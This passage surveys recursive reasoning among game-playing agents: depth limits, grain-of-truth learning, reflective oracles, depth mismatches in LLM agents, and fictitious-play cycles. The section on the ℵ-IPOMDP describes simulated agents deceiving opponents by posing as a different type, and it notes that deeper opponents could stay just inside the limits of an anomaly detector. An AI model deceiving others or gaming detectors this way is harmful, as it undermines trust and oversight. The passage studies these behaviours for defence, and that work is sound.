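If an agent considers M models at each depth, reaching depth *l* means solving on the order of M^*l* POMDPs. Ten models per depth require about a thousand POMDPs at depth 3 and a hundred thousand at depth 5. Solving even one is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of moves, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Over an unlimited number of moves, no algorithm can solve POMDPs in general. The computation also grows exponentially with the number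 of opponents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reported that the best earlier result for problems with no special structure to exploit was five agents in total.

Recursive modeling takes far less computation when the agents can see the full state of the world, which *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes. A then no longer has to track everything B might have heard, so it can compute one strategy per level and reuse it at the next. The computation is proportional to the number of levels, so doubling the depth doubles it instead of squaring it. The assumption of full visibility is far from true in a crisis where each side guards its intelligence.

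### The ceiling

Faster computers allow deeper nesting, but the agent's hypotheses still end where the nesting does. An agent at depth k considers only opponents at depth k − 1 and below. Bayes's rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. So if the opponent is at depth k or deeper, the agent cannot identify it correctly, however much evidence it sees, and will settle on whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

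An agent runs into a contradiction if it adds opponents of its own depth to the list and tries to predict them all. Suppose a guard's program could correctly predict every possible raider program and always went to the gate it predicted. One possible raider program runs the guard's program and then picks the other gate, so any prediction the guard makes about that raider is false. If both programs try to simulate each other, neither finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by working out what his opponent thinks he thinks. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, the result that no program can tell for every other program whether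 it will ever stop.

The ceiling limits how well an agent can explain an opponent, but a wrong explanation can still give good forecasts. In the inspection game, raiders at levels 1 and 5 both go south, so a guard who has never conceived of level 5 can still correctly predict a level-5 raider's move in a single round by assuming it is at level 1. The guard is in danger when a deeper opponent knows which hypotheses the guard holds and deliberately acts to fit a wrong one.

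### Learning with a grain of truth

An agent that can learn its opponent's strategy may not need to derive it. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see all the moves. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if the players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, the players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational.

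Some arithmetic shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose a guard gives the raider's true strategy a prior probability of 1 percent. The guard's forecast is a weighted average over all the strategies it considers, so the probability it assigns to the raider's sequence of moves is always at least a hundredth of the probability under the true strategy. A forecast that gave each move only nine-tenths of its true probability in every round would fall below this limit by round 44, so errors of a fixed size cannot persist.

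It is hard to find a set of strategies that is rich enough to be interesting and still contains the best responses to beliefs about it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth and reach an equilibrium, in which they either cooperate forever or both defect from some point on. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment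 it is learning about. Including every conceivable strategy doesn't help either, because there are too many for each to have a positive probability.

### Two obstacles

John Nachbar found in 1997 that the problem goes deeper than a shortage of good examples. In the summary that Wyeth and colleagues give of this result and a 2005 sequel, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties in certain repeated games:

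- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomizes, the set has a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy plays with at least some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

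The inspection game shows how these conflict. Suppose the guard follows a deterministic rule that predicts the raider from past rounds, then goes to the predicted gate. A raider that follows the same rule with the gates swapped always goes to the gate where the guard is not. By symmetry, the guard has to regard this raider as possible. If the guard ever learned to predict this raider, it would go to the same gate, but the two never meet. The guard must therefore fail either to learn or to respond well to what it has learned.

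Nachbar's theorem applies to games that meet two conditions. No action is always at least as good as the rest, and the most a player can guarantee itself with a definite choice is less than the most it can guarantee itself by seeing the opponent's choice first. In the inspection game those two amounts are −1 and 1. In assurance both are 2, because striking guarantees 2 and a player who sees a strike coming can get no more than 2. In chicken both are 1. Of the three crisis games, the theorem therefore applies only to the inspection game, where each side gains by being unpredictable.

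Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. In the inspection game, a rational player has no reason to randomize unless its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. Foster and Young added small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs. An exact tie then has probability zero, so the players don't randomize. If each could predict the other's choices, one of them would exploit the other. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the players therefore almost certainly never learn to predict each other, and play does not reach an equilibrium.

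### Reflective oracles and their price

Leike and colleagues got around these results with an idealized device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than, say, one-half. This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one-half and either answer is allowed. The guard and the raider who endlessly outguess each other are in the same position, and the consistent answer is the 50/50 equilibrium.

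The strategies that programs can compute with the oracle include every ordinary computable strategy and best responses to beliefs about the whole set, so players who choose from this set can have a grain of truth. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the set lacks purity. It contains a strategy that goes down the list of all programs and does the opposite of the first program in round one, the second in round two, and so on. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because the set does not allow payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can produce exact ties.

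The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that that paper neither fully stated nor proved the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the proof, showing that play approaches equilibrium when players with suitably broad beliefs know the game and share an oracle.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. At least one such oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations, but nobody can tell how good the current one is. A more serious problem is that all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It seems especially unlikely to hold for rival military systems built in secret.

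Players who don't know the game can also be kept from equilibrium by their initial beliefs. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players of matching pennies, which has the same structure as the inspection game. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but each starts out nearly certain that any change will bring it zero reward forever, so neither tries. Play never reaches an equilibrium even though both players have a grain of truth.

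Convergence returns if the players use *Thompson sampling*. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore, which is fine when little is at stake but dangerous when one wrong move does permanent damage. Even with Thompson sampling, the players learn only about situations that occur, so their beliefs about how the other would respond to a move that nobody makes may be wrong. For example, a successful deterrent threat is never carried out, so its target may never find out whether it was real.

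A related approach has the agent predict itself along with everything else. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct an agent that is uncertain of its own future strategy and keeps beliefs about it, as people do when they make plans they may not follow. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train a practical version. Their agent uses a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, to predict its own actions, observations and rewards. The agent simulates possible futures inside this model, shifts its behavior toward the actions that do best, and then retrains the model on the results. They relate the stable point of this training to Nash equilibrium and to the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, a concept from Meulemans and colleagues (2025) for agents that model themselves as part of the world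 they predict. Self-prediction removes the artificial line between the agent and its environment, but the agent still depends on a model it learned from experience.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

An agent that can't explain an opponent's behavior may still notice that it is odd. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a defense called ℵ-IPOMDP (pronounced "aleph-IPOMDP"). They number their agents' levels from −1, but the levels below start from 0, as in level-k models.

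They first show how the deception works in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is level 1 and considers three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes offers at random. The other two try to keep as much as they can, but one needs to keep at least 10 percent and the other at least 50 percent. These greedy senders start near zero and raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver refuses until the offers stop improving. A random sender doesn't react to refusals, so the receiver's best policy against it is to accept every offer.

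A level-2 sender can simulate all of this and poses as the random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a greedy level-0 sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. For the rest of the game, the receiver still believes that the sender is random. Bayes's rule does not protect the receiver, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, including eleven stingy ones in a row. On average, a deceiver that needs to keep at least 10 percent keeps 40 percent more than the receiver expects, and one that needs to keep at least half keeps 70 percent more.

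The ℵ-mechanism compares the sender's behavior with each type the receiver can imagine, using two tests:

- **Typical behavior.** If a type's moves don't depend on what has happened before, the receiver can check whether each move appears about as often as it should. Otherwise the receiver simulates many games against that type, compresses each sequence of moves with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well as the simulated ones. A sender that keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well. A parameter δ sets how strict the test is.
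- **Typical reward.** The receiver also simulates how much it should have earned by now against that type. Its real earnings have to fall between two percentiles of the simulated ones, ω and 1 − ω. With ω = 0.1, the middle 80 percent of outcomes pass, and with ω = 0.3 only the middle 40 percent do.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops using its beliefs to choose its actions. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every offer.

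Refusing hurts the receiver too, so a receiver that reconsidered at that point would prefer to accept. The threat is credible because the refusal is built into the receiver's program, like the locked steering wheel in the game of chicken. The threat also depends on the sender reasoning deeply enough to simulate the receiver and foresee the refusal.

In the simulations, the deceivers still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total earnings plausible. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The sender that needed to keep half took part only when the tests were lenient, because the offers it had to make under stricter tests were not worth making. The less demanding sender adjusted its offers while it could profit, then set off the alarm and ended the game.

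A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the receiver earns more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. Against the less demanding deceiver, some combinations left the receiver's earnings almost the same as with no defense, and others cut them by more than half. The settings that worked best against one deceiver were not the best against the other.

The mechanism did better in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which stays in force for 12 rounds. The column player doesn't know which it is and has to infer it from the row player's moves, because both see their payoffs only at the end. These are the row player's payoffs:

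| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies and the row player knows it. A level-0 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top, which yields an average of 2, compared with two-thirds for bottom. A level-1 column player correctly takes this as a sign of table 1 and chooses middle, where it loses nothing. A level-2 row player opens with bottom to suggest table 2. The level-1 column player then chooses left, which would be safe in table 2 but loses 4 in table 1. On average, the row player's payoff is about 7 points higher than the column player's in each round. But a level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, winning 2 each time the row player plays bottom. The level-2 row player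 can't conceive of such an opponent and attributes the strange choices to chance.

With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player detects that no column player it can model would choose right so often. It switches to top, the row with the better worst case, which is also the honest move. The level-3 column player responds with middle, and both get 0. In this game the row player has a safe fallback that doesn't reduce its payoff, whereas in the ultimatum game the only fallback is to give up the income.

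### False alarms

The main weakness is that a strict detector also rejects honest opponents. With ω = 0.1, a sender that really is random falls outside the accepted range of rewards about 20 percent of the time in each round, because of where the cutoffs are. With ω = 0.3, the figure is about 60 percent. A single failure in any of the 12 rounds rules the type out permanently. In the simulations, strict settings left the receiver with very little against a truly random sender, which couldn't change its behavior in response to the refusals.

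The problem gets worse if deceivers are rare. Suppose one opponent in ten is a deceiver, and the detector catches all of them but wrongly accuses 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 opponents, it raises 28 alarms, and 18 of them are false. In the assurance game, each false alarm could start a war, since striking has the better worst case.

Alon and colleagues see a parallel with paranoia. Psychologists sometimes attribute paranoia to over-mentalising, or reading too many layers of intention into other people, and Alon and colleagues cite their own 2023 paper, *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, for this mechanism. An oversensitive detector could produce similar behavior in someone who hardly models other people's intentions at all, because anything unexpected looks like a trick. The opponent may only have made an innocent mistake, or the agent may have started with the wrong probabilities. An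 opponent that reasons less deeply than expected could also trigger the detector, because the agent in these simulations considers only opponents exactly one level below it.

Generosity can also trigger the reward test, which flags earnings that are too high as well as too low. Alon and colleagues suggest that the test could ignore unexpectedly high earnings, but they also mention the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who is generous at first in order to trap the children.

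They propose several improvements. The agent could consider every level below its own, and the detector could report a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. If the players could communicate, the agent might warn its opponent instead of refusing permanently. None of this would stop a deeper opponent from simulating the detector and staying just inside its limits. The agent could also learn from experience how strict to be or how deeply to reason, but an opponent that knows the agent is learning can manipulate what it learns.

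## When reasoning one step further makes the outcome worse

Even when an agent can choose how deeply to reason, extra depth can lower its payoff as well as waste computing time. People call this overthinking, but the word covers three different mistakes, and each needs its own remedy.

### Three kinds of overthinking

An agent may overestimate how deeply its opponent reasons. The player who reasons all the way to 0 in a guessing game against ordinary people makes this mistake, and so does the guard who reasons three levels deeper than the raider. The remedy is to estimate the opponent's depth more accurately. Being able to reason ten steps ahead does no harm if the agent can tell when to stop after one.

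An agent may also make more errors as the chain of reasoning gets longer. When Zhang and Sarkar traced the failures of the language model Sonnet 4.6 at greater depths, they found that it had misjudged the length of the chain but calculated its best responses correctly. Miscounting by one level reverses the agent's choice in chicken, where the choice alternates from one level to the next, but usually doesn't change it in assurance.

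The least obvious mistake is to reason exactly as deeply as the other side when the two need to differ by a step. Two level-2 drivers in chicken crash for this reason. Each calculates correctly but assumes the other is a level-1 driver who will swerve.

### Equal depth in cooperative tasks

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2026) studies this last mistake in agents built on LLaMA-3.3-70B. It measures depth by *theory of mind (ToM) order*, the number of layers of "what the other believes about me" that an agent represents. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's move and responds to that. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1. Order 0 therefore corresponds to level 1 in a level-k model. Each agent's program fixes its order by making the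 language model predict the partner's move at that depth before choosing its own.

In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Both earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In one version, each agent remembers only its partner's last choice. Every run starts from a failed round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An order-0 agent sees A and switches to B.
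- An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

An order-1 agent therefore succeeds immediately with a partner of order 0 or 2, and both then have reason to repeat their choices. Two order-1 agents both stay. In all other pairs, both agents switch together for 15 rounds.

Mu and colleagues also tried a version in which the agents see running totals of their partner's choices, along with three richer tasks. In two of these, the agents walk across a grid to separate targets without colliding, and in the second grid one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. In the third, the cooking video game Overcooked, they make and deliver onion soup in a small symmetrical kitchen. The table gives averages over 30 runs, in points out of 75 for the matrix game and in steps to completion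 for the other tasks. Failed runs are counted at the step limit of 30 or 100. Ranges cover both ways of assigning the roles.

| Orders | Matrix game, one-round memory | Matrix game, running totals | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
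| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0–22.0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |

Two agents tossing coins would average 37.5 points in the matrix game, so the mismatched pairs did worse than if they had not reasoned at all. This is partly because Mu and colleagues forced the first round to fail, since about half of the runs would otherwise coordinate by luck and stay coordinated. The zeros therefore measure how badly these pairs recover from a failure, and a typical first meeting would go better. With running totals, pairs that switch together build up nearly equal counts for A and B, and the model's slight randomness occasionally lets them escape.

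Earlier studies also found that higher-order agents sometimes did worse, and attributed this to the models' weak reasoning or to excessive reasoning. Mu and colleagues argue that mismatched orders are a deeper cause. The matrix game supports this because its zero scores result from correct reasoning, so a more capable model running the same program would also score zero.

However, their category of "misaligned" pairs combines two different mistakes. Agents of equal order fail because each underrates its partner, while an order-2 agent fails with an order-0 partner because it overrates that partner. The orders also may not have to be adjacent. An order-3 agent would expect an order-2 partner to switch, so it would stay with A and coordinate perfectly with an order-0 agent. With only two options, agents coordinate when the gap between their orders is odd. The experiments stopped at order 2,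 so they do not show whether the richer tasks follow the same pattern.

### An agent that adjusts its depth

A player with limited depth has to estimate its opponent's depth in order to respond well, as Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, pointed out. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does this by keeping three predictors of its partner, one each for orders 0, 1 and 2. At every step it does the following:

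1. Each predictor names the move that a partner of its order would make.
2. The agent picks one of these predictions, favoring predictors that have been accurate so far.
3. It chooses the action that fits best with the predicted move.
4. It sees the partner's real move and updates each predictor's record.

The agent can use either of two rules for the second step. *Follow-the-Leader* always uses the predictor with the fewest errors so far. *Hedge* gives every predictor a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after each error. It then picks a predictor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. When a round with an order-1 partner fails, only the order-1 predictor is right. The chance of picking it rises from 33 percent to 58 percent after one such round and 79 percent after two.

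Both rules work well with partners of fixed order. In the matrix game, Follow-the-Leader scores 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. The 5-point difference equals one lost round, which is consistent with the agent starting by assuming order 0. Hedge scores between 70 and 73. Mu and colleagues also had the agents play Overcooked with a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps across different partners, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. But the trained agent also averaged 49, so estimating the partner's order gave little or no advantage over ordinary training.

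When both agents adapt, Follow-the-Leader scores 0 in the matrix game because two copies that see the same history reach the same conclusion. Each first takes the other for order 0 and stays put. Each then sees that the other stayed, concludes that it is order 1, and switches. This makes order 0 look plausible again, and the agents keep misjudging each other for the rest of the game. Two Hedge agents score 68 with one-round memory and 64 with running totals because their random choices eventually differ, with a four in nine chance of this in the first round. After one success, all three predictors expect the partner to repeat its move, so the agents stay coordinated.

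Randomness helps here because both agents want to keep the same outcome, whereas the guard and the raider have no such shared interest. An adversary could also manipulate the predictors' records, just as the raider can manipulate the guard's. Hedge has some protection against this because, if the penalty for errors suits the length of the game, its expected errors exceed those of the best single predictor by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But an opponent that reasons more deeply may make all three predictors wrong, and matching the best of them then helps little.

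Even among cooperating agents, matching orders matters less when more combinations of actions succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game, so that two of the three choices would fit any move by the partner, and raised the model's randomness setting from 0.1 to 0.9. With one-round memory, equal orders then scored between 41 and 59, close to the 50 that random choice would earn. Orders 0 and 1 still scored about 74, but orders 1 and 2 dropped to between 47 and 61, no better than some of the misaligned pairs. Mu and colleagues conclude that alignment matters most when the best action is clear and the agents choose it reliably. They changed both conditions at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

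### Depth against an adversary

In a contest, neither agent wants the other to predict it, so both have an incentive to reason further. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) reports simulations of four zero-sum games. Three are versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses each once, and the higher token wins the round. As in the inspection game, random play guarantees an average score of zero, so deeper reasoning can help only against an opponent whose play has a pattern.

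Order-0 agents look for patterns in their opponent's past moves. If the opponent has mostly played paper, they play scissors. An order-1 agent that has mostly played paper itself expects scissors, so it plays rock. Higher-order agents also keep the lower-order predictions, with a level of confidence in each that starts at zero. An agent becomes more confident in a higher order of theory of mind only when that order predicts correctly and no lower order made the same prediction. This rule makes the agent less likely to overrate its opponent. Agents more than one order above their opponent did about as well as agents exactly one order above, unlike the level-k guard, who cannot drop to a lower level.

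Orders 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents one order below them in most conditions. Order 3 barely beat order 2. In the token game, where scores run from −1 to 1, order 3's average score was above 0.1 only if the opponent did not learn. Order 4 had almost no advantage over order 3. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, whichever of those two gave more weight to recent moves usually won.

De Weerd and colleagues attribute the order-3 agent's weak result to its order-2 opponent's changes in strategy. Both agents begin by playing as if they were order 0. Each finds that its first-order predictions are right and moves up to order 1, and then both move up to order 2 in the same way. The order-2 agent can no longer explain its opponent's play, so all its predictions fail, it loses confidence in them, and it drops back to order 0. The order-3 agent tries to exploit this by playing at order 1, but the order-2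 agent can recognize that, so the cycle starts again. The order-2 agent is hard to exploit because its failed predictions keep making it change strategy.

Deeper reasoning helps even less against less predictable opponents. In the version of rock–paper–scissors where two actions beat each move, an order-2 agent that learned slowly lost to an order-1 agent. The simulations may also overstate the benefit of deeper reasoning, because their agents always take the action that looks best and never randomize on purpose. A later paper by the same team, *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), also found diminishing returns beyond order 2 in trading, where both sides can gain.

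These results seem to fit the fact that people rarely reason more than two steps. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked whether evolution could have produced that limit even if deeper reasoning required no extra brain resources. They simulated Bayesian learners of orders 0 to 4 in two games: hide-and-seek, which has the same structure as the inspection game, and "battle of the sexes", in which two players prefer different choices but do best by making the same one. They then used the average payoffs over 512 rounds to simulate evolution, with types that earned more than average becoming more common.

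In hide-and-seek, the deeper player always won, although its gain shrank as the gap in orders grew. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to more complicated models making it harder to learn about an opponent. Even so, order-0 agents died out first, then order-1 agents and so on, until only order 4 remained. In the cooperative game, pairs of order-0 or order-1 agents failed to coordinate, much like Mu and colleagues' equal pairs, but agents of order 2 or higher coordinated well with partners of their own order. When two order-2 agents played together, one came to believe its partner was order 0 and the other came to believe its partner was order 1. Both were wrong, but they then behaved like an order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent. Evolution in this game led to a mixture of orders 1 and 2.

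In this model, cooperation therefore limits reasoning to two steps. Simulated populations that played both games stayed at orders 1 and 2 only if enough of their encounters were cooperative, and longer games lowered the share required. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) found that limited reasoning also evolves in the Centipede Game, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game, provided individuals sometimes make mistakes in their reasoning.

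In competitive simulations, De Weerd and colleagues found almost no advantage for order 4, whereas Devaine and colleagues found that it takes over the population. Devaine and colleagues gave their agents many more rounds to learn and used a different learning method, and in an evolutionary model even a small advantage is enough to take over if it persists. Neither study shows which difference matters. A finding that extra depth stops helping after two steps is therefore weak evidence that rival AI systems will both stop there. A developer whose system meets the same adversary thousands of times may still gain from a third or fourth step.

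### Early attempts to train recursive reasoners

In 2019, two papers brought recursive reasoning into multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn in a shared environment. The first method, PR2, comes from Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For each action it might take, a PR2 agent predicts how the opponent would respond, then favors actions that do well against the predicted responses. The agent cannot see the opponent's strategy, so it estimates the chance of response *b* to its own action *a* as

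ρ(b | a) ∝ exp(Q(a, b))

where Q(a, b) is the agent's own expected payoff. The more a response would benefit the agent, the more likely the agent expects it to be. This is reasonable for a teammate with the same goal. In the inspection game, however, the formula gives a guard an 88 percent chance that the raider will come to whichever gate the guard chooses, although the raider wants to do the opposite. In assurance, an agent that holds would expect the other side to hold with a probability of 98 percent.

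In a game whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose each of two actions half the time, two PR2 agents reached the equilibrium, while ordinary gradient learners circled it. Wen and colleagues also proved that PR2 converges when it plays against itself in certain symmetric games with a single equilibrium. PR2 outperformed every other method tested in a cooperative navigation task. Against adversaries it beat most of its rivals, but it lost to MADDPG and did particularly badly at a task that required deceiving an opponent. Wen and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG's access to PR2's exact strategy during training, but PR2's assumption of a helpful opponent may also have contributed.

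The second method, GR2, extends PR2 to any number of levels. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) introduces it and tests levels 1 to 3. One version follows the level-k rule and another follows cognitive hierarchy. To keep the computation manageable, GR2 replaces random choices at the lower levels with single actions and reuses the same network parameters at every second level.

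Wen, Yang and Wang report that GR2 agents ended up close to equilibrium in guessing games, but depth explains little of the improvement. With ten players and a target of 0.7 times the average, where the equilibrium is 0, GR2 reached 0.3 at level 1 and 0.0 at level 3. PR2, which also reasons one level deep, reached only 9.8. Getting near equilibrium is also different from winning against people. In a stag hunt, which has the same structure as an assurance game, both GR2 and PR2 agents learned to cooperate and earned the maximum, and deeper GR2 agents got there faster. But GR2 inherits PR2's formula, and Wen, Yang and Wang say that the agent first has to believe that its partner may cooperate. The result is therefore weak evidence about armed rivals who have reason to doubt this.

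Recursive agents can do worse when they reason at a higher level, so the GR2 paper's corollary that higher-level strategies "weakly dominate" lower-level ones, meaning that they never do worse, cannot hold for such agents in general. With an order-0 partner, Mu and colleagues' order-2 agent scores 0, while an order-1 agent scores 75. In higher-order versions of LOLA, extra levels can even make learning diverge.

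Later work dropped the assumption that the opponent is helpful. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), agents learn to predict what their opponents know by looking back at what those opponents observed. One test is a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a grid collecting items and cannot see each other's stock. Moreno and colleagues report that agents with higher-order beliefs outperform agents with lower-order ones. This is stronger evidence that depth can help against an adversary than PR2 or GR2 provides. But a real adversary is unlikely to share its observations for training. The computation also grows exponentially with each order, while Moreno and colleagues expect the benefits to diminish quickly.

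## Repeated adaptation: when agents settle and when they cycle

An agent that meets the same opponent many times doesn't have to reason ahead. It can act, see what happens and adjust. The simplest way to adjust is *best-response dynamics*, in which each player chooses the best response to the other's last move. Both players are naive learners, because each acts as if the other would repeat that move.

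### Responding to the last move

Suppose two drivers in chicken have just gone straight and crashed. If both revise at the same time, they both swerve, then both go straight and crash again, and repeat this cycle forever. Each averages −1.5 a round, compared with 2.75 in the mixed equilibrium. If they take turns revising instead, the first driver swerves, the other has no reason to change, and they reach an equilibrium in one move. But the driver who revises first gets 1 and the other gets 4, so each would rather wait.

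In an assurance game, the order in which the two sides revise their moves can determine whether they end up at peace or at war. Suppose one side has struck and the other has held. If both revise at once, they swap moves, and keep swapping. If the side that struck revises first, it switches to holding, and both hold from then on. If the side that held revises first, it switches to striking, and both strike from then on.

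The guard and the raider never settle under either arrangement.

Simultaneous best-response dynamics is the same calculation as level-k reasoning, with rounds in place of levels. If the guard and the raider both start at the north gate, they visit the gates in the same order as successive levels chose them. A level-k agent works through the steps before it acts, but adapting agents play out every step and suffer the consequences, including any crashes.

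### Responding to the whole record

In *fictitious play*, the players have a longer memory. Each counts the opponent's past moves, treats the frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. George Brown described the method in a 1949 RAND report as a way to solve zero-sum games. Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies approach an equilibrium in those games, and in 1961 Miyasawa extended the result to games with two players and two actions each.

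In Chicken, this convergence can do little for the drivers. Suppose they start again from a crash and both update at once. Each has only seen the other go straight, so both swerve until the recorded share of "straight" falls below one in eight, which happens after nine rounds. They crash in the tenth round and every eighth round after that. Each driver's share of "straight" approaches one-eighth, consistent with the theorem. But because the two always make the same choice, they crash eight times as often as drivers who randomize independently.

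A small difference between their records would end this, because one driver would go straight a round early and the other would then keep swerving. It also helps if the players take turns updating. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players updated alternately and that later writers adopted simultaneous updating, which is easier to analyze. Berger proved that the alternating version always ends in a pure equilibrium if the game has no ties and has an *ordinal potential*. An ordinal potential gives each outcome a score that rises whenever one player improves its own payoff by changing only its own action. Chicken and assurance have such a score. The inspection game can't have one, because its players' improving moves form a loop, and the score would have to rise at every step yet return to its starting value.

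Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) showed that fictitious play does not find an equilibrium in every game, contrary to game theorists' earlier hopes. Its counterexample needs only three actions per player. In one version, a guard and a raider each choose one of three gates arranged in a circle. The guard earns 1 by choosing the raider's gate, and the raider earns 1 by choosing the gate just before the guard's. All other payoffs are 0, so in three of the nine combinations neither player earns anything. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each gate a third of the time.

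If both start at gate 1, the raider eventually moves to gate 3 and the guard follows. The raider then moves to gate 2 and later back to gate 1, with the guard following each time, and the lap begins again. Neither player switches until its opponent's recent moves outweigh the old ones, and the record keeps getting longer. Each stretch between switches is therefore about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap of six stretches takes nearly ten times as long as the previous lap. The frequencies can't settle because each new stretch makes up almost a third of the whole record by the time it ends.

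Shapley's proof covers a class of games whose payoffs have the same ordering, and it still holds if the players take turns updating. He thought fictitious play fails only in games that mix coordination with competition. In each round of the cycle, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their combined payoff is 1, compared with two-thirds in equilibrium.

### Which cycles last

Learners might pass through many cycles without staying in them. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for which cycles are stable, meaning that learners who start near the cycle keep following it. They draw a point for every combination of definite actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by changing alone. A cycle is a closed route along these arrows. Each switch on the route changes the players' accumulated payoffs by a fixed linear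 rule, so a full lap multiplies them by a matrix. If the cycle is stable, the matrix has one dominant factor, greater than 1, by which each lap lengthens. In Shapley's game, this factor is the near-tenfold increase. The test also checks that learners on the lengthening path would make the switches in the right order, and it runs in polynomial time. Any cycle with no arrows leading out of it passes automatically.

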